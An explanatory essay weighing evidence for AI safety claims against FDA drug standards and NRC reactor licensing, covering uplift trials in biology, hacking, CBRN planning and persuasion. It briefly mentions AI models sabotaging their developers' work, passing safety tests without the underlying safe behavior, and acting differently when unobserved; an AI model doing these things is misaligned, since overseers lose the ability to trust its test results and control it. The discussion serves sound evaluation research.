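In August 2000, FDA approved the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax spores, without using the Animal Rule. FDA used the drug's concentration in human blood as a surrogate endpoint. Studies showed that people who took the drug reached at least the concentration associated with better survival in animals exposed to anthrax. FDA also knew that ciprofloxacin worked against other bacterial infections in people, including pneumonia.

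A surrogate endpoint can make a trial shorter or smaller, because a company can often measure it sooner or more precisely than survival. In its 2026 draft guidance, FDA says a surrogate can support traditional approval if studies have validated it as a predictor of clinical benefit, and accelerated approval if it is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. Accelerated approval, which FDA introduced in 1992, requires the company to verify the benefit in later studies. It still requires substantial evidence, but that evidence may be about the surrogate rather than the benefit itself.

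The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its final results on the heart drugs encainide and flecainide in 1991, shows how a surrogate can mislead. Heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and both drugs suppress those beats, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

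The drugs suppressed the surrogate, extra heartbeats, as intended, but still killed people. Extra beats predicted death among untreated patients, but that did not mean suppressing them would prevent death, and the drugs also did harm in some other way. FDA therefore asks for evidence that links a drug's effect on the surrogate to its effect on the clinical outcome. An AI developer would need the same kind of evidence, because training a model until it passes a safety test improves its score but may do little to improve the behavior that the score used to predict.

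### External controls

A company can also give the drug to everyone in a trial and compare them with patients outside it, who form an external control. For example, it might treat 12 infants who have a deadly genetic disease and compare them with the hospital records of untreated infants. In the draft guidance, FDA warns that such comparisons often have a high potential for bias because nobody assigned the patients to the two groups at random. It says they can still support a drug's effectiveness under six conditions.

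1. The natural history of the disease is well defined, so doctors know how many untreated infants survive to age two.
2. The untreated infants are very similar to the treated ones, for example in how severe their disease was at the start.
3. Other treatments that affect survival are very similar in both groups. If only the treated infants had modern ventilators, the ventilators might explain the difference.
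4. The endpoint is objective and meaningful, as survival is, and doctors define and measure it in the same way for both groups.
5. Observation starts at a comparable point. If the company counted from diagnosis in the records but from the first dose in the trial, it would leave out infants who died while waiting for treatment.
6. The estimated effect, from an analysis that the company specified in advance, is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

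The sixth condition requires more than statistical significance. Suppose 5 percent of the untreated infants survived to age two. If three of the 12 treated infants survive, the result is statistically significant, because three or more would survive only about 2 percent of the time if the drug were inert. But the treated infants might have been healthier from the start, with a 30 percent chance of surviving without the drug. Three or more would then survive about 75 percent of the time even if the drug did nothing, so bias alone could explain the result. If ten of the 12 survive, even a bias this large is an unlikely explanation, because ten or more would survive in only about one in 5,000 trials of an inert drug.

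The FDA may accept an external control that does not fully meet these conditions if the effect is large enough. AI developers would have trouble meeting the first condition when the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened. If the catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year without a safeguard, there is a 99 percent chance that it will not happen in a year with a useless safeguard.

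### The plausible mechanism framework

Some genetic diseases affect so few people that a company cannot recruit enough for an ordinary trial. FDA proposed an approach to these diseases in draft guidance in February 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes its five elements. The company identifies the specific abnormality that causes the disease and develops a therapy that targets it or a closely related step in the disease process. It relies on a well-characterized account of how the disease progresses in untreated patients, confirms that the therapy reached its target, and shows that patients' outcomes or the course of their disease improved.

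The framework does not lower the legal standard. The company still needs one adequate and well-controlled investigation with confirmatory evidence, but the first study in humans may serve as that investigation, with the disease's natural history as its control. After approval, FDA is likely to require more safety data, as well as effectiveness data if the benefit might fade. The draft prioritizes gene editing and RNA-based therapies, but FDA has said other kinds of therapy could use the framework.

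Under the most novel part, a company with an FDA-licensed gene-editing therapy may be able to add versions for other mutations on the basis of a well-supported mechanism. This is reasonable when a new version uses the same editing method and differs mainly in the short RNA guide that directs the editor to its target. An AI developer might similarly want clearance for one version of a model to cover the next, but further training can change a network's behavior in unplanned ways. The developer would first have to show that the update had not changed safety-relevant behavior.

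### Causal knowledge in place of the missing trial

Each of these routes uses knowledge of causes to replace part of the evidence that a randomized trial would have provided, and much of that knowledge comes from experiments. Researchers learned how tecovirimat works by studying cells and infected animals before anyone used the mechanism to predict its effect in people. Trials that measure both a surrogate and a clinical outcome can show whether drugs that improve one also improve the other. Records of untreated patients come from observation, not experiments, which is partly why FDA requires such a large effect when a company uses them as a control.

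An AI version of the Animal Rule would be most useful for testing safeguards. A developer could rely on stand-in tasks if it understood how the harm occurs and how the safeguard prevents it, and if the safeguard worked in several settings. The tasks would have to measure something close to the real harm. The developer would also need an equivalent of the human dose, such as an estimate of the time, skill and computing power a real attacker would use.

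Developers could come closest to meeting these conditions in parts of cybersecurity. Engineers can trace how an attack exploits a particular flaw, repair the flaw and confirm that the same attack fails. They know much less about what would stop a model from sabotaging its developer's work, because the causes of sabotage lie in patterns learned in training, which researchers can only partly interpret. A developer could show that a safeguard reduced sabotage in 20 simulated offices and still lack the understanding of mechanism that FDA requires before it relies on animal studies.

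## Controlled experiments on AI held against the drug standard

Researchers can run a controlled trial with volunteers who work on harmless tasks, since they can't run one on real terrorists. In this kind of experiment, called an uplift trial, some participants have an AI system's help and others do not. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do.

### A laboratory trial with novices

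The largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no experience of laboratory biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to learn techniques needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

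Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and left them to pick the right chemicals from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants did a warm-up task with pipettes, then a core sequence of three tasks: keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, assembling two rings of DNA without errors, and using cells to produce a harmless virus. A fifth task, measuring RNA, was not part of the core sequence.

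Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

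Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a single typical task of this kind was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results. Using the same model, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

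### How the trial compares with a good drug trial

FDA's list of features for an adequate and well-controlled investigation can be applied to this trial almost line by line.

| Feature | What Hong and colleagues did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Blocked AI tools for 76 people but left them the rest of the internet | Yes |
| Selection | Admitted people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Yes, for novices |
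| Random assignment | Had an independent statistician draw the groups using public random numbers | Yes |
| Blinding | Hid the groups from the staff who judged the samples, but not from the participants | In part |
| Endpoint | Used laboratory measurements with numerical cutoffs | Yes, though one cutoff changed |
| Protocol | Registered the main outcome before the start, and the analysis plan before learning who was in which group | Yes |
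| Analysis | Counted everyone, including people who left early | Yes |
| Standardized product | Let participants switch among many models and added new ones midway | No |

The incomplete blinding is probably a minor flaw. A participant who learned that she would not get AI might have tried less hard, but a machine counted the living cells, so people's hopes about the result would not have biased the count. The changed cutoff deserves more attention. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because their own staff could not make more than that with the participants' supplies. They did this before anyone unblinded the data, so they could not have chosen the cutoff to favor one group.

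The lack of a standardized product is a bigger departure from drug law. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The trial therefore tested access to the best chatbots of that summer, and no developer could cite it as a test of its own model.

The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. The core sequence was far harder than expected, and at the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

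### Other uplift trials

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned a similar trial for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers set 157 participants three simulated attacks and gave a random half access to AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Most estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. Half of the people with AI ran into a refusal, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards.

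Novices gain much more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked for up to 13 hours on biology problems that needed no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven AI developers to have reported a trial of its own. That trial had groups of 8 to 10 people. Anthropic has since tested Claude Mythos Preview on virology problems. Participants without AI scored 0.27 on average and those with the strongest version of the model scored 0.68, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the company's safety evaluations. People using Mythos Preview still made an average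 of 4.3 critical errors.

Amazon ran a larger trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 people with little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased model, another worked without it, and a third wrote plans without it and then revised them with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. Radiological attacks were the only category in which the model gave material uplift, as Amazon had defined it in advance. Amazon then trained the model against that weakness, updated its filters and repeated the test. This time the model stayed below the threshold for material uplift.

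### Persuasion experiments

The strongest controlled evidence on AI concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, and a computer randomly assigned them a partner who argued for it. Participants did not know whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

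| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

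Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether length and speed explained the AI's lead over the debaters. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared.

Most of the effect was temporary. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A drug company with results like these could claim an immediate effect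 on the label, but it would have trouble claiming a lasting one.

Apart from durability, these experiments fit the drug standard well. They had control groups, random assignment, partial blinding and a plan registered in advance. The participants were ordinary adults, the group that people worried about AI propaganda want to protect, and the donations were real behavior. One team ran all four experiments on one online platform, so a flaw in the platform could have affected every result. But the team was trying to show that an effect exists, which is what the drug standard was designed to test.

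### Why a null result does not prove safety

A drug company has to show that its drug has an effect, so if it tests the drug on too few patients, it will probably get an inconclusive result and fail to meet the standard. A developer that says its model is safe to release has to show that the model does *not* have some effect, such as helping novices make a virus. If it tests the model on too few novices, it will probably get an inconclusive result too, but it can announce that it found no significant uplift.

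The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a trial in which Beam's developer gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that the sample was small, contained a significant outlier and produced no statistically significant result, yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors." The trial does not support that conclusion, because it had too few participants and too noisy a result to show much. It also compared one AI model with another, so even if it had been large and had precisely measured no difference between them, both models could have helped a great deal.

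How large would a convincing trial have to be? Let *p* and *q* be the true success rates without and with AI, and let each group have *n* people. The standard error of the observed difference, its typical chance variation, is roughly

√{[*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/*n*}.

At the one-sided significance level of 0.025 that is usual for drugs, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For the trial to have 80 percent power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

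*n* = 2.80² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*q* − *p*)².

If AI raises success from 5 percent to 10 percent, then *n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80. A trial of their size would fail to detect such a doubling at least three times in four.

Proving safety requires a different test. The developer names the largest rise it considers tolerable, say five percentage points, and assumes that its model causes at least that much unless the data show otherwise. The developer passes only if the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the rise is below five points. A small, noisy trial fails this test. If the true success rate is 5 percent in both groups, the developer needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0475)/0.0025, or about 300 people per group, for an 80 percent chance of passing.

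The biology trial would not have met the drug standard. Its main result has a 95 percent confidence interval running from a completion rate about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher, by Newcombe's method, which is common for small counts. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial lacked statistical power, but their overall conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is still somewhat stronger than this interval supports, because a rise of 7 points would more than double the internet group's success rate.

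A limit of five points may also be too high. If ten novices a decade seriously tried to make a dangerous virus, a five-point rise would mean one extra success every 20 years on average. Ruling out a one-point rise would take about 7,500 people per group, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision.

Other features that make a drug trial strict can make a safety trial lenient. Counting everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the protocol, keeps a drug company from dropping inconvenient patients, but in an AI trial, people who skip sessions dilute any effect the AI has. Among the 128 participants in the biology trial who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap widened to 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent and became statistically significant. Amazon's rule for material uplift has the same problem. The model had to improve the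 same measure both for people who planned with it from the start and for people who revised an earlier plan, and each improvement had to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These requirements protect against false alarms, but a safety test needs more protection against false reassurance.

The safety clauses of drug law provide some of that protection because they count an inconclusive result against the applicant. Under such a rule, the biology trial alone would not have cleared any of the models it tested.

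### From volunteers to attackers

A trial with 300 people per group would still tell a developer only about the tasks, people and models in it.

The tasks in the biology trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not need to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, and the researchers simplified some steps, particularly DNA assembly. In Amazon's trial, as Gupta and colleagues stress, nobody carried out a plan, so the success rates came from expert judgment. No experiment links either kind of result to the number of real attacks. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and biologists how the biology trial's results had changed their views of the risk (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The answers may be sensible, but drug law does not count expert impressions as controlled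 investigations.

The participants also differed from the people developers fear. Most were undergraduates who earned an hourly wage, could not study at home and stopped after eight weeks. A determined attacker might keep trying for years. The more worrying attackers may not be novices. In an account published by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial notes that it covered only the threat of a novice using AI to do laboratory work he could not otherwise do. A trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

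Developers also replace their models quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports improved scientific reasoning in what was then the company's most capable model. A drug, by contrast, keeps the same molecule while it is on the market, so a good trial from 1995 can still support its use today.

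The METR post proposes a partial solution, which is to run a large trial about every six months and use the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. In drug terms, the quick tests would be surrogate endpoints and the trials would validate them. In the first attempt at validation, the surrogate predicted the trial result poorly. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet access to o3 and rival models produced no significant rise in completion of the core sequence. The proposal also depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial goes badly, which a developer cannot do once it has published its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

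Money is a smaller obstacle. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 600 people would cost about $7.5 million, far less than many drug trials.

Participants also may not have drawn out the models' full ability. In the biology trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Some people hardly used the AI. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, however, so more use alone may not have helped. The computer-based trial gives a stronger reason for concern, because the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices must sometimes have ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. Attackers may be just as clumsy, and a claim about ordinary users should be tested by measuring ordinary users' results. But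 users can learn to get more from a model, so a developer that releases one for years has to consider what they will be able to do with it by the end of that period.

### The stand-in tasks and the Animal Rule

Under the Animal Rule, drug law allows tests on monkeys to substitute for tests on people, so it might also allow producing a harmless virus to substitute for producing a dangerous one. These substitute tasks meet some of the rule's conditions but not others.

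The experiments come closest to the drug standard in their endpoint. Someone who can grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus has learned skills needed to make a dangerous one, so completing the core sequence is clearly related to the harm. A grade on a written plan is a weaker endpoint, because someone can write a reasonable plan without being able to carry it out.

Scientists also understand the laboratory steps well, but they know less about how AI changes a novice's chances of completing them. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes in DNA sequences and in their choice of chemicals. If those mistakes were the main obstacle, uplift could rise suddenly once a model stopped making them, whereas better models might change little if the obstacle was participants' poor manual skills. The trial's results don't show which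 explanation is right, so it is risky to extend them to the next model.

The rule normally requires an effect in more than one species. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test uplift in several settings, and the results so far conflict. Novices became about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but showed no clear gain in completing the sequence of laboratory tasks. If a drug protected monkeys but not rabbits, FDA would want to know which animal was the better guide to humans. The laboratory trial is surely the better guide to whether AI helps novices make a virus, but the computer-based trial may be the better guide to whether it helps them plan an attack or design a DNA sequence.

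Finally, a company has to know enough to choose an effective human dose. Participants in the biology trial had at most 156 hours with the models. Nobody has established how many hours a real attacker would spend, how skilled they would be, or what other software they would use. This gap matters more for a claim of safety than for a claim of benefit, because a null result at a low dose is weak evidence that a high dose would also have no effect.

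### Claims that could meet the drug standard

Developers and researchers could meet the drug standard for some claims today. Hackenburg and colleagues have nearly done so for the claim that certain AI models change people's opinions more than expert humans do, at least immediately after a text conversation. If an independent team found the same effect in a similar experiment, the case would be strong. This is evidence of a potential danger, so it would help a regulator more than a developer seeking clearance.

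A developer would do better with claims about safeguards. The persuasion experiments already tested a prototype safeguard by slowing the AI down and shortening its messages, and random assignment showed that it worked. A developer could likewise give one group of novices a model with its biology filter and another group the same model without it. Because the developer would be claiming an effect, a small or careless trial would count against it, as it does for a drug company. It would have to choose tasks on which the unfiltered model helps a lot. If only 5 percent of people succeed without the filter, showing that the filter halves this figure would take about 900 people per group. The developer would also have to repeat the trial as attackers found ways around the filter, a problem that makers of blood pressure drugs don't face.

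Experiments can also test some claims that an effect is absent, if the claims are narrow enough. A trial with about 600 participants could test the claim that "this version of the model raises novices' completion of these three tasks by less than five points, given 156 hours of use." A regulator would still have to decide whether the result was worth knowing, since a new version would soon replace the one tested.

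The claim most people care about, that a model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe, could not meet the standard because it covers experts as well as novices, periods of years as well as weeks, and tasks that no ethics board would let researchers set. An uplift trial also would not help show that a model will almost never sabotage its users' work, because that depends on what the model does across millions of tasks, including those in which it does not suspect a test.

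## What reasonable assurance requires of a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge a reactor's safety before the plant starts up. It relies on designs, calculations, inspections and tests of components, because nobody can run a few hundred reactors to see how many melt down. Under section 50.57 of its regulations, the NRC may issue an operating license only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run "without endangering the health and safety of the public."

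### The level of safety and the degree of confidence

Adequate protection is a level of safety, while reasonable assurance is a degree of confidence that a plant reaches it. Suppose a rule sets the level by requiring a steel vessel to withstand twice the pressure of the worst accident the designers considered. If one inspector measures the vessel's thickness in three places and another measures it in 300, both may conclude that it meets the rule, but the second has more reason to be confident. A regulator can be almost certain that a plant meets a lax rule, or unsure whether it meets a strict one. People who ask for "more safety" may therefore want either a stricter rule or stronger evidence that the plant meets the present one.

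Brown drew the same distinction in slides for his staff. He said that conformity with NRC regulations generally establishes adequate protection, and he described reasonable assurance as "confidence based on a reasonable review." The Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission, before it issues a combined license to build and run a reactor, to find reasonable assurance that the company will conform to the license, the Act and the Commission's rules.

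Congress attached no number to either phrase. When it passed the Act in 1954, no American utility had yet run a commercial reactor, so any figure would have been little better than a guess. Brown adds that the standard for adequacy changes as the technology improves, and that the Commission may weigh accident risks, past performance and the state of the art in applying it. Engineers can now estimate how often a reactor will have a serious accident, but the NRC treats those estimates as one of several considerations, not as the definition of adequate protection.

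### Open questions and unknown hazards

The Supreme Court first considered when the government must be sure a reactor is safe in Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union (1961). A company wanted to build an experimental breeder reactor near Detroit, and labor unions objected that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had allowed construction to begin while safety questions remained open. The Court upheld the permit. The agency could leave those questions open during construction, as long as it made a definite finding of safety before the reactor operated. The company was building at its own risk, since it might never receive an operating license. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the agency to settle safety questions before construction.

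The NRC's regulations later followed the same two-step approach, according to *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980), a note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. To grant a construction permit, the Commission needed reasonable assurance that the open questions would have satisfactory answers by the time the plant was finished. It then had to make a second finding, about the plant as built, before the plant could run.

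In Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC (1975), opponents of the Maine Yankee plant challenged its operating license, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the NRC. The court treated the Act's "adequate protection" and the regulation's "reasonable assurance" as interchangeable, which helps explain why people still confuse them. It also held that a plant's compliance with the regulations creates a presumption of safety, and that the NRC need not speculate about hazards that current technology and data cannot assess.

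Reactor law is more lenient than drug law about gaps in knowledge about safety. Under drug law, such a gap counts against the company, but once a reactor meets the rules, anyone who raises a further hazard needs clear evidence of actual danger.

### The place of cost

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that let it weigh cost against benefit when deciding whether to order changes to existing plants, known as backfits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued. In Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck the rule down because it did not make clear when the Commission could consider cost. The Commission may consider cost when deciding whether to require more than adequate protection, but not when deciding what adequate protection requires.

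Suppose a cooling pump is too weak to provide adequate protection. The owner must replace it or shut the plant down, whether the new pump costs $1 million or $500 million. If the pump already provides adequate protection, the Commission may consider whether the added safety of a better one is worth the money.

The two cases are easy to separate only if everyone knows where adequate protection ends. The NRC rewrote its rule without defining the term, the group sued again, and in 1989 the same court upheld the new version. It reasoned that the Commission should be free to make case-by-case judgments instead of applying "a mechanical verbal formula or a set of objective standards." The Commission could therefore still avoid ordering an upgrade because of its expense by concluding that the plant already provided adequate protection, and courts would rarely be able to tell that expense was the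 reason.

### The corroded shell at Oyster Creek

The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey shows how these ideas apply to a piece of steel. In 2005 its operator, AmerGen, asked the NRC to extend the plant's 40-year license by 20 years. Renewing a license requires a narrower finding than issuing one. The Commission must find reasonable assurance that the plant will keep meeting its existing requirements as it ages.

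The reactor sat inside a steel shell about 100 feet tall, shaped like an upside-down light bulb and designed to hold in radioactive material if a cooling pipe broke. Sand supported part of the shell from outside. In the late 1980s the plant's owner discovered that water had leaked through cracks in a pool liner above, overwhelmed a drain and soaked the sand, which held the moisture against the steel. The shell had been 1.154 inches thick in that region and had lost about 0.35 inch in the worst area. The owner removed the sand, cleaned the steel and coated it with three layers of epoxy.

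AmerGen believed that this had stopped the corrosion, so its renewal application included no further measurements of the shell's thickness there. Six citizens' and environmental groups objected. While the case was pending, AmerGen first promised to measure the thickness once by ultrasound, then promised to do it every ten years, and finally every four. The groups argued that four years between measurements was still too long.

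A three-judge panel heard the dispute. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2007) explains the panel's reasoning, which is mostly simple arithmetic.

| Quantity | Inches |
|---|---|
| Thinnest average from the grids of measurements inside the shell | 0.800 |
| Required average thickness | 0.736 |
| Margin | 0.064 |
| Fastest corrosion the board considered plausible, per year | 0.0035 |
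| Corrosion between measurements, over four years | 0.014 |

The margin was more than four times the thickness of metal that could corrode away between measurements. The steel would have had to corrode at 0.016 inch a year to use up the margin in four years. The board also thought that the epoxy would prevent any corrosion, and that water from any new leak would drain to the bottom of the region, where the margin was at least 0.229 inch.

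The same figures suggest the groups were right to object to the original plan. Over 20 years, corrosion at 0.0035 inch a year would remove 0.07 inch, slightly more than the margin. Without measurements, AmerGen would have had to rely entirely on the epoxy and on workers' ability to see damage to it.

The required thickness of 0.736 inch included a large safety margin. General Electric had calculated that a shell of that thickness could carry twice the stress it would face if an earthquake struck while the pool above was full of water and the pressure inside the shell was below normal. A shell slightly thinner than the limit would have violated the plant's requirements but probably would not have collapsed.

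AmerGen had the burden of proof, but anyone who gives a specific reason for refusing a license must first offer enough evidence to make that reason credible. Only then must the applicant rebut it. The groups' corrosion expert suggested, for example, that the epoxy on the shell would deteriorate because the coating on the floor beside it had. The board answered that the two coatings served different purposes and that workers had applied them differently.

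### No fixed confidence level

The groups also argued that reasonable assurance should mean 95 percent confidence that the shell was thick enough. The board rejected this, and so did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on appeal. The Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2009) states that reasonable assurance depends on sound technical judgment about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations, not on 95 percent confidence or any other fixed percentage. AmerGen had to prove compliance by a preponderance of the evidence.

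A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose inspectors estimate a shell's average thickness at 0.740 inch, with a standard error of 0.030. If their measurements are the only evidence, the chance that the true average exceeds 0.736 is about 55 percent, which satisfies the preponderance standard. To be 95 percent confident, they would need an estimate of at least 0.785.

A reactor could pass with a 55 percent chance that its shell meets the limit, but the limit allows for twice the expected stress. The NRC gets most of its confidence from strict limits and cautious assumptions, then accepts ordinary proof that the plant meets them. This works as long as the limits are strict. At Oyster Creek the choice of confidence level may not have mattered, because an estimate of 0.800 inch would have passed the 95 percent test with any standard error below about 0.039 inch.

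A confidence level would not have settled the harder question of whether AmerGen had measured in the right places, since a confidence interval can be narrow even when the measurements come from the wrong ones. The board relied on grids of measurements taken inside the shell. The groups said that some of these grids lay above the worst corrosion, and preferred measurements taken from outside. The board found that the outside measurements exaggerated the damage, because workers had chosen thin spots and then ground them flatter to fit the instrument. But the inside measurements could also mislead. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum* (2008) reports that in one section of the shell they showed roughly the original thickness, although inspectors could see considerable corrosion there.

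One of the judges, Anthony Baratta, partly shared this concern. He agreed with his colleagues' findings of fact, but thought the thickness data were so limited that AmerGen should complete a cautious three-dimensional analysis of the actual shell before the renewal period began. AmerGen had already promised such an analysis. The Commission told its staff to examine the results closely, but did not require them to finish that review before the license was renewed.

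In the autumn of 2008, while the appeal was pending, inspectors found blistered epoxy and a rust stain on the shell. The stain was visible in a 2006 video, but nobody had reported it at the time. Water had also leaked into the region again. These findings weakened the board's view that corrosion was not reasonably likely, but its fallback calculation still held, because AmerGen estimated that the shell had lost only 0.0034 inch of steel under the blister. The Commission refused to reopen the case, over a partial dissent by Commissioner Gregory Jaczko, who would have admitted the inspection report as evidence.

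The groups then went to a federal appeals court. Judge Fisher (2011), in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, asked both sides whether the Fukushima disaster changed anything, and upheld the renewal two months after the accident. The court applied substantial-evidence review and did not reweigh the evidence.

### The presumption that compliance is enough

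AmerGen won largely by showing that it met existing requirements. The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the regulations. In *Proposed Guidelines for Applying Risk-Informed Decisionmaking in License Amendment Reviews*, Travers (1999), then the agency's top staff official, traced this presumption to a 1973 ruling on Maine Yankee. Travers explained that the staff could rebut it, but would have to show that protection was inadequate or that extra conditions were justified.

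Travers gave the example of the Callaway plant in Missouri, whose owner wanted to repair steam generator tubes with a material that nobody had considered when the NRC wrote its rules. The repair met the existing requirements, but that showed little about its safety. In such cases, Travers wanted reviewers to ask the company about the added risk. If the company refused to answer, the NRC could reject the request. He expected such cases to be rare. In a sample of about 700 submissions, about 10 percent proposed changes that might be large enough to show up in a model of the whole plant's risk, and he expected only a few of those to affect the risk substantially.

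Brown gave similar advice about new designs. Compliance is normally necessary and sufficient, but reviewers should speak up if a novel feature creates a danger the rules don't cover. To justify new requirements, a reviewer needs to show that failure has become more likely or more harmful in the case at hand, not just that the design is new. Brown also told reviewers that a design far from its limits needs little checking, but that they should probably do independent calculations for one close to its limits.

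The presumption combines the claim that this plant meets the rules with the claim that plants which meet the rules are safe. The applicant proves the first, while the second depends on the experiments, calculations and operating experience behind the rules. If the NRC is 99 percent sure of each, it can be at least 98 percent sure that the plant is safe (0.99 × 0.99). If it is 99 percent sure that the plant complies but only 60 percent sure that the rules are good enough, that minimum falls to about 59 percent, and more thorough inspection could raise it only to 60 percent.

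Oyster Creek's twofold allowance for stress came from a code that mechanical engineers had been revising for decades. AI developers have no comparable code. Even conclusive proof that a model passed every test in its developer's safety policy would support a claim of safety only as far as passing those tests predicts safe behavior in use. A regulator that presumed safety from compliance before anyone had established that link would lack evidence for the presumption.

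### Too much discretion?

*Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, written soon after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, argued that the NRC's discretion had made a finding of reasonable assurance impossible to rebut. The agency could postpone hard questions until a plant was built, when the owner had already spent a fortune and refusing a license was hardest. Opponents could not normally challenge the regulations in a licensing hearing. Problems that affected many plants were harder to raise than problems at a single plant, because the NRC could set them aside for separate study and an opponent who wanted to raise one had to show that it had a special connection to the plant in question.

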